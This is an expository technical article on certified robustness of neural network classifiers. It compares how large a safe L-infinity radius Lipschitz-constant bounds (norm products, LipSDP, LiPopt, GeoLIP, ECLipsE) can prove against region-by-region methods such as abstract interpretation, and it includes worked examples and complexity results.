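# Lipschitz certificates versus abstract interpretation and symbolic verification: how large a safe radius each can prove for a neural network

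## What a safe radius is and what it means to prove one

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Small changes to the input can alter its decision. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a slight change to an image of a traffic sign changes the network's classification from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Robustness verification means trying to prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of a given input. A distance for which the proof succeeds is a safe radius.

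Two families of methods produce such proofs. The first computes a Lipschitz constant, a single number that limits how fast the whole network's outputs can change, and uses it to derive a safe radius at any input. The second, which includes abstract interpretation and symbolic propagation, bounds the network's possible outputs over a region around one input at a time. Both families give valid radii, but the radii can differ widely for the same network and image.

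### Scores, margins and balls

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness, write the standard model, a feed-forward ReLU network with $\ell$ layers, as

$$z_1 = x,\qquad \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i,\qquad z_i = \max(0, \hat z_i),\qquad f(x) = \hat z_\ell .$$

Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights $W_i$ and adds a vector of biases $b_i$. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. A neuron is on when its value before the ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. The last layer's outputs are the scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

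Let $c$ be the predicted class at an input $x_0$ and $j$ a rival class. The margin is the difference $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$, and the decision changes when it reaches zero. A region around $x_0$ is therefore safe if, for every rival, the smallest margin anywhere in the region is above zero. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines local robustness by comparing the decision at nearby inputs with the decision at $x_0$, not with the true class. A misclassified image can therefore have a large safe radius, because the radius guarantees only that the decision stays the same.

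The usual region is a ball in the L-infinity norm. The L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ is a box containing every input whose coordinates each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lets each pixel change independently by up to one percent of the brightness range. The L2 ball instead limits the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 ball of the same radius fits inside the box, and in high dimension the box extends much farther at its corners. For example, an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so a corner of the box of radius 0.01 lies at Euclidean distance $0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.28$ from the centre.

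*Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains why verification work favours L-infinity. A limit on how much each pixel can change is easy to interpret, and the L-infinity ball is a box, which linear constraints can describe exactly, unlike a round ball.

### The robust radius, from above and from below

The robust radius of a network at an input is the largest L-infinity distance within which the decision never changes. It is also called the maximum safe radius (Wu and colleagues), the decision boundary distance (Marro and Lombardi), the minimum adversarial distortion and the local robustness radius (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026), though the norm varies between papers.

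The robust radius can be computed by hand for a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and two classes with the scores $2h_1$ and $h_2$. At the input (2, 1) the neurons have the values 3 and 1, the scores are 6 and 1, and the margin is 5. While both neurons are on, the margin equals $x_1 + 3x_2$. The worst change of up to $\varepsilon$ per input lowers both inputs by $\varepsilon$ and the margin by $4\varepsilon$, so the margin reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 1.25$. If neither input changes by more than 1.25, $h_1$ stays on, and where $h_2$ is off the margin is $2h_1$, which is positive. The robust radius is therefore exactly 1.25. In Euclidean distance, the nearest point with a zero margin is about 1.58 away.

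Suppose the robust radius is unknown. An attack, meaning a search for an adversarial example, might try the point (0.5, −0.5). The scores there are 0 and 1, so the decision changes. The robust radius therefore cannot exceed the distance to that point, 1.5. A proof gives a lower bound. Inside the box of radius $\varepsilon$, $h_1$ is at least $3 - 2\varepsilon$ and $h_2$ is at most $1 + 2\varepsilon$, so the margin is at least $2(3 - 2\varepsilon) - (1 + 2\varepsilon) = 5 - 6\varepsilon$. This is positive for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.83. The proven radius is a third smaller than the true one because the calculation combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, and no single input produces both.

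*Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) draws three nested boxes, the middle of which represents the classifier's true robustness. A stronger attack shrinks the outer box, and a stronger verification method enlarges the inner one.

Wu and colleagues call the upper bound from a found adversarial example loose. Marro and Lombardi measured the gap on small networks for which they could also compute exact distances, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A pool of seven attacks overestimated the true distance by only 2.04 to 4.65 percent on average. Attacks are good estimators at that scale, though a failed search never rules out a nearer adversarial example. According to *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022), researchers understand little about the gap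 between certified lower bounds and the true minimum.

### Sound, complete, and the radius that belongs to a method

A verification method is sound if it never certifies an unsafe region. It is complete if it also proves every safe region, given enough time. The interval calculation above is sound but incomplete, because it cannot prove that the box of radius 1 around (2, 1) is safe, even though it is. When an incomplete method fails, the failure alone does not show whether the region is unsafe or the bounds were too loose. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that, in abstract interpretation too, a network may satisfy a property that the chosen abstraction cannot prove. It presents training with abstract interpretation as a way to steer networks towards ones that the method can verify.

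A method's maximum verifiable radius at a given input is the largest radius it can prove safe there. Yang and colleagues use the term for the radius they obtain from a Lipschitz constant, but it suits any method. If the method is sound, this radius never exceeds the robust radius. In the example, the maximum verifiable radius of interval arithmetic at (2, 1) is 0.83, and a sharper method would prove a larger radius for the same network. Two sound methods can be compared fairly on the same network and image because the robust radius is the same for both. Even if that radius is unknown, the method that proves the larger radius comes closer to it.

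### Why the exact radius is hard to find

The small example could be solved by hand because two hidden neurons have only four combinations of on and off, and the network is linear within each combination. A network with $n$ ReLU neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only where it has to. They used it to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that a single data point on a network of that size can still take a few hours.

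Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which would mean that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP. The claim was correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof. Membership in NP requires a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that it always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-off state of every neuron, which reduces the check to solving a linear program. They also repaired the hardness half, which encodes 3SAT, a standard hard problem of logic, as a network. Their version needs just one hidden layer and one output, so verification is NP-hard even for shallow networks.

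Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample. Marro and Lombardi prove this for L-infinity attacks on ReLU classifiers and conclude that the opposite task, proving that no adversarial example exists, is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also places the problem solved by complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN in coNP. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that the problem lies in coNP for the L1 and L-infinity norms, whose balls have flat faces and can therefore be described by linear constraints. His argument does not extend to L2, where the constraints are not linear and the complexity is presumably higher.

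Worst-case theorems may not describe the networks people use, but verifying those networks has also been hard in practice. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that, despite considerable progress in complete verification, challenging properties often remain infeasible to verify within reasonable computing budgets.

Approximating the radius is also hard. Weng and colleagues measure a method by the ratio of the true minimum distortion to the certified radius. For the L1 norm, they prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ on networks with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2. Li and colleagues cite this result for the broader claim that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant fraction of the robust radius, but the theorem covers only the L1 norm and does not by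 itself settle the L-infinity case. The theorem also concerns guarantees over all networks, so a fast method may still come close to the true radius on many of them.

### Why the Lipschitz constant is no easier

A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of a function if the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input, for stated norms. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the smallest such number over a region $\mathcal{X}$ as

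$$L(f, \mathcal{X}) = \sup_{x \neq y \,\in\, \mathcal{X}} \frac{\lVert f(y) - f(x)\rVert_\beta}{\lVert y - x\rVert_\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for the norms on inputs and outputs. The constant is global if $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole input space and local if $\mathcal{X}$ is a smaller region. The local constant is never the larger of the two.

For a single margin and L-infinity changes to the input, the Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of the absolute slopes in all input directions. In the small network this sum is 1 + 3 = 4 with both neurons on, 2 + 2 = 4 with only $h_1$ on, 2 with only $h_2$ on, and 0 with both off. The global constant, which can be reused for any input, is therefore 4. Dividing the margin of 5 by 4 gives 1.25, exactly the robust radius. Multiplying the two layers' norms gives a looser upper bound of 6 on the constant, which proves a radius of 5/6,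 or about 0.83. This is a third smaller than the robust radius and no better than the result from interval arithmetic.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly, however, again meant going through every combination of on and off ReLUs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that computing the constant is NP-hard in every Lp norm for networks with a single hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it is NP-hard. Listing all the regions on which the network is linear takes time of the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for width $n$ and $d$ inputs, and they show that, under a standard complexity assumption, no method can do essentially better. Jordan and Dimakis had already shown, under the same assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm for L1 and L-infinity can guarantee an approximation ratio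 much better than linear in the size of the network. Their own exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an exception for a special architecture: the L1 constant can be computed in polynomial time for ReLU networks built to compute convex functions.

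Practical methods in both families therefore overestimate either the Lipschitz constant or the set of possible outputs. This keeps the proof sound but usually shrinks the radius they can prove.

### One constant, or fresh bounds for every region

The argument for using a single Lipschitz constant is that it can be reused. Yang and colleagues argue that once we have an upper bound on the global constant, we can find a safe radius at any input by simple arithmetic on the network's scores there, without considering its inner structure. For a large batch of images, this soon saves more computation than finding the bound required. The constant also works for L2 and other norms whose balls are not boxes. Yang and colleagues concede that the method has low precision, because the constant describes the network only through an upper limit on its rate of change.

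Those who prefer to compute new bounds for each image think the work is worthwhile, even when it is repeated in a binary search over radii. Their reason is that the bounds only need to hold in a small region around the image. Yang and colleagues observed in their experiments that a significant share of the neurons stay on or stay off throughout such a region, and a symbolic method loses no precision on those neurons. A global Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, even far from the image. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) describes the global constant of a deep network as typically very large, and Weng and colleagues found that the radii from products of layer norms are often close to zero.

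The two positions part on these points:

- Precision, or how much of the robust radius the over-estimates give away. Here the second family usually has the advantage for L-infinity.
- Locality. A Lipschitz constant computed for one region is smaller or equal, but it holds only there, and it gives up part of the reuse that made the constant attractive. Weng and colleagues offer one algorithm of each kind, linear bounds and a local Lipschitz bound, so the border between the families is not sharp.
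- Norm and training. Li and colleagues rate Lipschitz bounds as loose for typical networks but potentially tight for networks whose training keeps the constant small, and a round L2 ball suits them better than it suits a box.
- Cost, which depends on the number of images as much as on the size of the network.
- Soundness in floating-point arithmetic. The definitions above treat the network as a function on real numbers, whereas the program that runs it rounds at almost every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes that program as the thing to verify, and a radius from either family may need a correction before it applies there.

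## How a Lipschitz constant yields a radius for every input

Once a network's Lipschitz constant is known, computing the radius at an input takes only a subtraction to get the margin and then a division. Yang and colleagues propose using this quick check to filter large batches. Any region that fits inside the Lipschitz radius is safe, so a slower verifier has to examine only the rest.

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves that dividing the margin by one global Lipschitz constant can be exact in principle. Many functions produce the same decision boundary, and he assumes that training may choose among them. For any boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, at least one of these functions lets the method certify every point that is robust at a given radius. Ideally, the function's margin is proportional to the distance from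 the boundary, so dividing it by the constant gives that distance. In practice, the certified radius can fall short because ordinary training produces less suitable functions, whose constants are also hard to bound. ReLU networks have a further limitation under Euclidean distance, because the points at a fixed distance from a corner of the boundary form a curved surface that a piecewise linear function cannot match exactly.

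### From a margin to a radius

Write $g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ for the margin over rival $j$, and suppose that $L_j$ bounds its change per unit of L-infinity change in the input. If no coordinate changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the margin falls by at most $L_j\varepsilon$:

$$g_j(x') \ge g_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon .$$

The right-hand side is positive for every $\varepsilon$ below $g_j(x)/L_j$. The decision holds only if all rivals stay behind, so the safe radius is

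$$r_\infty(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

A rival with a larger margin can determine the minimum radius if its constant is large enough. A margin of 4 with a constant of 4 gives a radius of 1, whereas a margin of 6 with a constant of 12 gives 0.5. The constant for a pair of classes is the same whichever of the two the network predicts, so 45 constants, one per pair, cover every input to a ten-class network.

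The smallest valid $L_j$ follows from a theorem that Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, take as their starting point. The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function is the largest value of its gradient's dual norm. For L-infinity changes to the input, the dual norm is the L1 norm, which gives the sum of absolute slopes used in the previous section:

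$$L_j = \sup_x \lVert \nabla g_j(x) \rVert_1 .$$

If every coordinate may move by up to one unit, the worst change moves each one against the sign of its slope, so the absolute values of the slopes add up. A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, but the kinks have zero volume, so leaving them out does not change the supremum.

### Starting from a Euclidean constant

Many tools instead compute an $L$ such that the whole vector of scores moves by at most $L$ times the Euclidean length of the input change. Turning this $L$ into an L-infinity radius takes two conversions.

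Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a factor of $\sqrt 2$ from the geometry of the scores. Let $m$ be the smallest margin at $x$. The shortest way to a tie lowers the top score by $m/2$ and raises the rival's score by $m/2$. The length of that move is

$$\sqrt{(m/2)^2 + (m/2)^2} = \frac{m}{\sqrt 2}.$$

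An input change of Euclidean length $r$ moves the score vector by at most $Lr$, so the decision cannot change if $Lr < m/\sqrt 2$.

The factor $\sqrt n$ comes from the corners of the L-infinity ball, which lie at Euclidean distance $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ from its centre. The two safe radii are therefore

$$r_2 = \frac{m}{\sqrt 2\,L}, \qquad r_\infty = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2n}\,L}.$$

For MNIST, where $n = 784$, the L-infinity formula divides the margin by $\sqrt{1568}\,L$, or about $39.6\,L$. With a margin of 5 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the Euclidean radius is 3.54 and the L-infinity radius is 0.126. For an Lp norm with $p$ above 2, the Euclidean radius is divided by $n^{1/2 - 1/p}$. For L1, the Euclidean radius applies unchanged, because the Euclidean length of a change never exceeds its L1 length. Yang and colleagues give the same Euclidean radius, but their general formula overstates the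 L-infinity radius for networks with more than two classes.

Both conversions assume a worst case that a network may not reach. The factor $\sqrt n$ is exact only if the margin is equally sensitive to every pixel. If the margin depends equally on only $k$ pixels, the sum of the absolute slopes is $\sqrt k$ times the Euclidean norm of the gradient. The factor $\sqrt 2$ is exact only if the steepest change in the scores raises the rival's score as much as it lowers the winner's.

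The network with two inputs from the previous section shows both losses. Its score vector has the Euclidean constant $2\sqrt 2$, which gives an L-infinity radius of 0.88 at the input (2, 1). Using the Euclidean constant of the margin itself, $\sqrt{10}$, avoids the $\sqrt 2$ step and raises the radius to 1.12. The margin's L-infinity constant of 4 gives the full 1.25. A tool for Euclidean constants can always bound a margin directly, because the margin is the output of a network whose last weight matrix is the difference of two rows of the original. This takes one computation per pair of classes and does not remove the factor $\sqrt n$.

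That factor can make the bound much looser. Latorre and colleagues multiplied Euclidean bounds by $\sqrt n$ to compare them with bounds computed for L-infinity. On random networks with one hidden layer, the converted bounds were too large to fit on their plots.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The simplest global bound follows a change through the network one layer at a time. A weight matrix enlarges a change by at most the matrix's norm, and a ReLU never enlarges it. The constant is therefore at most

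$$\lVert W_{\ell-1} \rVert \cdots \lVert W_2 \rVert \, \lVert W_1 \rVert .$$

The norm of a matrix is its largest singular value for Euclidean changes and its largest sum of absolute values in any row for L-infinity changes. The product of the layers' norms is valid for any network of this kind and takes little time to compute, but it is calculated as if the worst change leaving one layer were also the worst change entering the next.

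Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite earlier measurements in which the product exceeds tighter values by factors from $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$. The largest comes from a network of 100 layers with random weights. They trace the looseness to several causes, among them these:

- A neuron may never switch on. If $y = \max(0, 1000x)$ and $z = \max(0, -1000y)$, then $z$ is always zero and its constant is 0, but the product of the norms is a million.
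- Biases decide whether neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same inputs. For some networks with one hidden layer of $d$ neurons, changing only the biases moves the true constant between 0 and a value proportional to $d$, while the product does not change.
- The same function can have many sets of weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by that number leaves the function unchanged, but it can make the product as large as one likes.

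Rescaling neurons can also tighten the bound. For a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the plain product was 26.78. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling and reduced the bound to 21.94. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method described below, reduced it to 17.88 but took about nine times as long. Rescaling therefore achieved slightly more than half of ECLipsE's reduction.

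### LipSDP: using the shape of the activation function

The norm product uses only the fact that a ReLU does not enlarge changes. Fazlyab and colleagues also use the fact that its output never moves in the opposite direction to its input. Their condition, slope restriction, requires that

$$\alpha \le \frac{\varphi(u) - \varphi(v)}{u - v} \le \beta$$

for any two different values $u$ and $v$ of the neuron's input. The limits are 0 and 1 for ReLU and tanh, and 0 and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Most common activation functions satisfy the condition for some limits, and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends the method to some that do not.

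A function with one input shows how the method works:

$$f(x) = \max(0, 3x) - \max(0, 2x).$$

Let $x$ change by $d$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the resulting changes in the two ReLU outputs. Slope restriction places $a$ between 0 and $3d$, and $b$ between 0 and $2d$, so the products $a(3d - a)$ and $b(2d - b)$ are never negative. The output changes by $a - b$, and

$$9d^2 - (a-b)^2 = 2a(3d-a) + 3b(2d-b) + (3d-a-b)^2 + b^2 .$$

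No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most $3|d|$, which proves a Lipschitz constant of 3. The norm product gives $\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.10. The argument depends on finding suitable weights for the two slope conditions, and here those weights are 2 and 3.

LipSDP automates this search. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, it looks for the smallest $\rho$ and a matrix $T$ of non-negative weights such that

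$$\begin{bmatrix} -2\alpha\beta\, W_1^\top T W_1 - \rho I & (\alpha+\beta)\, W_1^\top T \\ (\alpha+\beta)\, T W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the quadratic expression defined by the matrix is never positive. When this holds, $\sqrt\rho$ is a Euclidean Lipschitz constant. In the example, $\rho$ is 9 and $T$ has diagonal entries 1 and 1.5, which are half the weights in the identity. The unknowns enter the matrix linearly, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem whose global minimum solvers can find. For deeper networks the matrix gains one block per layer, and in the formulation in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), only neighbouring layers share non-zero blocks.

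*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that, for one hidden layer, the inequality always has a solution. For ReLU, choosing $T = \lVert W_2\rVert^2 I$ yields the norm product, so the best solution is at least as good.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer modes that differ in the number of unknowns. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own weight, which makes $T$ diagonal, while LipSDP-Layer uses one weight for a whole layer. In the example, the Neuron mode gives a bound of 3 and the Layer mode about 3.05. The difference can be much larger when neurons in a layer have very different scales because, as Kuang and colleagues note, only the Neuron mode is unaffected by rescaling. With 3,000 neurons in one hidden layer, the Neuron mode took 735 seconds and the Layer mode 473. For a deep network, the user can also split the layers into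 groups, bound each group separately and multiply the results, which makes the bound somewhat less precise.

LipSDP ignores biases whatever weights are chosen, because biases do not appear in its inequality. The example has a true constant of 1, since its slope is 0 for negative $x$ and $3 - 2 = 1$ for positive $x$. But $\max(0, 3x) - \max(0, 2x - 100)$ has the same weight matrices, and its slope is 3 for $x$ between 0 and 50. A method that uses only the weights must give a bound that holds for both functions, so its bound for the example is at least 3.

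This also weakens one of the claims for LipSDP's accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds for MNIST networks almost equal the true constant, but they judge this by the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on that constant. This norm is the network's steepest slope when every ReLU is on, and some networks never reach that state. For the neuron that never switches on, the norm is a million and the true constant is 0. The comparison shows that LipSDP comes close to the best bound obtainable without using the biases, but the actual network's constant may be smaller.

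### The Network mode is invalid

The original paper also describes LipSDP-Network, which adds a weight for every pair of neurons and which the authors presented as the most accurate mode. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with a network of two tanh neurons:

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5 .$$

Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ this function stays within 0.0843 of a cosine, and its steepest slope is close to 1. In its weight matrices, $W_1$ has two equal entries and $W_2 = (-1, 1)$. The Network mode permits

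$$T = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With this $T$, the product $TW_1$ is zero and the lower right block equals $-T$. The matrix inequality then holds for every positive $\rho$, so the method would certify any constant, however small. A radius computed from such a constant could be arbitrarily large and would not guarantee safety within it.

The mistake is in a lemma about pairs of neurons. In effect, the lemma assumes that if one neuron's input rises more than another's, its output must rise at least as much as the other's. Suppose one ReLU's input goes from −1.5 to 0 and another's goes from 0 to 1. The first input rises more, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. The expression that should be non-negative under the lemma is −3 here (Pauli and colleagues print −2, but only the sign matters). Slope restriction limits how a neuron responds to changes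 in its own input, but it does not allow a comparison between two neurons that start at different points of the curve.

The diagonal modes do not use the faulty step. In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) separately confirm that LipSDP-Neuron is sound for one hidden layer by showing that it is the dual of a standard relaxation that gives a valid upper bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts $T$ to diagonal matrices expressly to avoid the counterexamples. Some later accounts omit the correction, however. Yang and colleagues (2021) still list the Network mode as an option, and the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) refers to the original lemma for the permitted choices of $T$. Anyone who computes a radius with LipSDP should therefore check that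 $T$ is diagonal.

Invalid constants can also come from methods that don't guarantee an upper bound. Sampling gradients at many inputs gives a lower bound on the constant. SeqLip splits the network into pairs of layers and relies on a greedy search. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that it may return too small a value, as do Latorre and colleagues.

### Bounds computed directly for L-infinity

Computing the L-infinity constant directly avoids the factor $\sqrt n$. By the chain rule, the gradient of a score or margin is a product of weight matrices with the slopes of the activation functions in between. Latorre and colleagues replace each slope by a free variable between 0 and 1 and maximise

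$$t^\top W_1^\top \,\mathrm{Diag}(s_1)\, W_2^\top \,\mathrm{Diag}(s_2) \cdots, \qquad -1 \le t_i \le 1,\quad 0 \le s_{i,k} \le 1 .$$

Maximizing over the variables $t_i$ selects the worst input direction and gives the L1 norm of the gradient. Since the slopes may take any combination of values, including some that no input produces, the maximum is an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Wang, Prakriya and Jha call this bound the formal global Lipschitz constant. Like LipSDP, it ignores biases.

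The expression is a polynomial, and maximising it exactly is hard. LiPopt, the method of Latorre and colleagues, instead proves upper bounds on it. A number $\lambda$ is an upper bound if $\lambda$ minus the polynomial is a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of products of the variables and of one minus the variables, after all of them have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the earlier example the slope is $3s_1 - 2s_2$, and

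$$3 - (3s_1 - 2s_2) = 3(1 - s_1) + 2s_2,$$

which proves that the slope never exceeds 3. Once the user fixes the highest degree of the products, finding the smallest provable $\lambda$ becomes a linear program. A higher degree can give a tighter bound, and the degree must be at least the number of weight layers.

These programs grow quickly with the degree: for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the general form has about 1.5 million unknowns at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. LiPopt reduces the number by leaving out products of variables that the network does not connect. Latorre and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, after removing 95 percent of the weights. For the score of the digit 8, the norm product bounded the Lipschitz constant by 691.5, while LiPopt proved bounds of 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4.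 Sampling gave a lower bound of 84.2, so the degree-4 bound was at most 5 percent too high. If a margin had the same constants, the degree-4 bound would certify radii 7.8 times as large as the norm product does.

Latorre and colleagues assume a differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, describe ReLU and its slope exactly, using polynomial equations and inequalities. If $u$ is a neuron's input and $v$ its slope, they require

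$$v(v-1) = 0, \qquad \left(v - \tfrac12\right)u \ge 0 .$$

The equation restricts the slope to 0 or 1, and the inequality makes it 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Similar constraints, which include the biases, link each layer's input to the previous layer's output, so the model excludes combinations of on and off neurons that no input can produce. Chen and colleagues also prove that the chain rule yields a valid Lipschitz constant even though the activation function has kinks.

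They then relax the exact problem to a series of semidefinite programs. The full second step of the series is impractical for networks with around a thousand inputs, so they simplify it. On a random, fully connected network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, their upper bound was 2.68, while sampling gave a lower bound of 1.86. LiPopt gave 4.68 at degree 3 and ran out of memory at degree 4. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) reports that on a trained MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, even the degree-3 linear program ran out of memory.

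GeoLIP, the tool of Wang, Prakriya and Jha, scales further. For networks with several layers, it uses the same slope conditions as LipSDP-Neuron but limits each coordinate of the input change separately instead of limiting the change's Euclidean length. For one hidden layer, Wang, Prakriya and Jha also prove that GeoLIP's bound is at most 1.783 times the formal constant. The formal constant leaves out the biases, so this guarantee does not conflict with the hardness of approximating the true L-infinity constant.

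Wang, Prakriya and Jha compared the methods on fully connected MNIST networks, again for the score of the digit 8:

| Hidden layers | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | LiPopt, degree 2 | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 16 neurons | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 1 layer of 256 neurons | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |
| 7 layers of 64 neurons | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | not applicable | 82,370,000 |

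The network with 16 hidden neurons was small enough to check every combination of on and off neurons. The resulting formal constant, 175.24, equals the sampled lower bound, so GeoLIP's bound was less than 6 percent too high. LiPopt's results look much weaker here than in its original paper, partly because the tests in that paper used a heavily pruned network and higher degrees. On a fully connected network with only 8 hidden neurons, LiPopt would have needed at least 200 hours at degree 3. On the deepest network, the direct method GeoLIP improves on the norm product by a factor of almost 10,000, but its bound is still more than seven times the sampled value, and nobody knows where between the two the true constant lies.

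### Global bounds for deeper networks

LipSDP's matrix grows with the total number of neurons, and most later work has tried to avoid solving for all of them at once. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the zero blocks between distant layers to split the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy.

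ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, solves one small semidefinite program per layer, working through the network in order. It passes a matrix from each layer to the next, which records the directions in which a change can grow as well as the largest growth so far, the only number the norm product carries. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, its running time grows in proportion to depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small programs with a formula and usually gives looser bounds, though newer variants with better formulas often recover part of the loss. EP-LipSDP instead rewrites LipSDP's whole problem in terms of eigenvalues, which keeps the same optimal value but needs much less memory than the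 usual solvers.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares several of these methods on random networks. SeqLip gave no result even with five layers. LipSDP and GeoLIP were reasonably accurate, but the computation they needed grew rapidly with network size, while the ECLipsE family handled networks of 30 to 70 layers. The most accurate new ECLipsE variant matched or improved on LipSDP-Neuron, partly because it used information about a chosen input region. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable in general than the norm product.

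This progress helps less with L-infinity radii, because LipSDP and the faster methods derived from it bound the Euclidean constant. On an MNIST network, even an exact Euclidean constant for each margin has to be multiplied by 28 to certify an L-infinity ball, whatever the network's depth.

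## How region-by-region verification finds a radius by binary search

A safe radius at one image concerns only the inputs near that image, so a proof can ignore the network's behavior elsewhere. The function $\max(0, 3x) - \max(0, 2x - 100)$ from the previous section has a global Lipschitz constant of 3, but within a distance of 5 from $x = -10$ both neurons are off and the output is 0. Computing each neuron's range over that region shows this immediately. This method also works directly on the L-infinity box, which avoids the factor $\sqrt n$.

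A region-by-region verifier takes an input and a radius, and either proves the box of that radius around the input safe or fails to. A binary search over radii uses these results to find the radius to report.

### Pushing a shape through the network

Abstract interpretation comes from software analysis, where it proves properties of a program without running it. For a network, the user first chooses an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes that a computer can store and transform. The verifier starts with a shape that contains the whole input region. For each layer $f_k$ it then applies an abstract transformer $f_k^\sharp$, which turns a shape containing all possible inputs of the layer into one containing all its possible outputs. If $\gamma(a)$ is the set of points in the shape $a$, the transformer is sound when

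$$f_k(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma\big(f_k^\sharp(a)\big).$$

Applying this rule layer by layer gives a final shape that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the region. If the predicted class has the highest score at every point of that shape, the region is safe. Otherwise the attempt is inconclusive.

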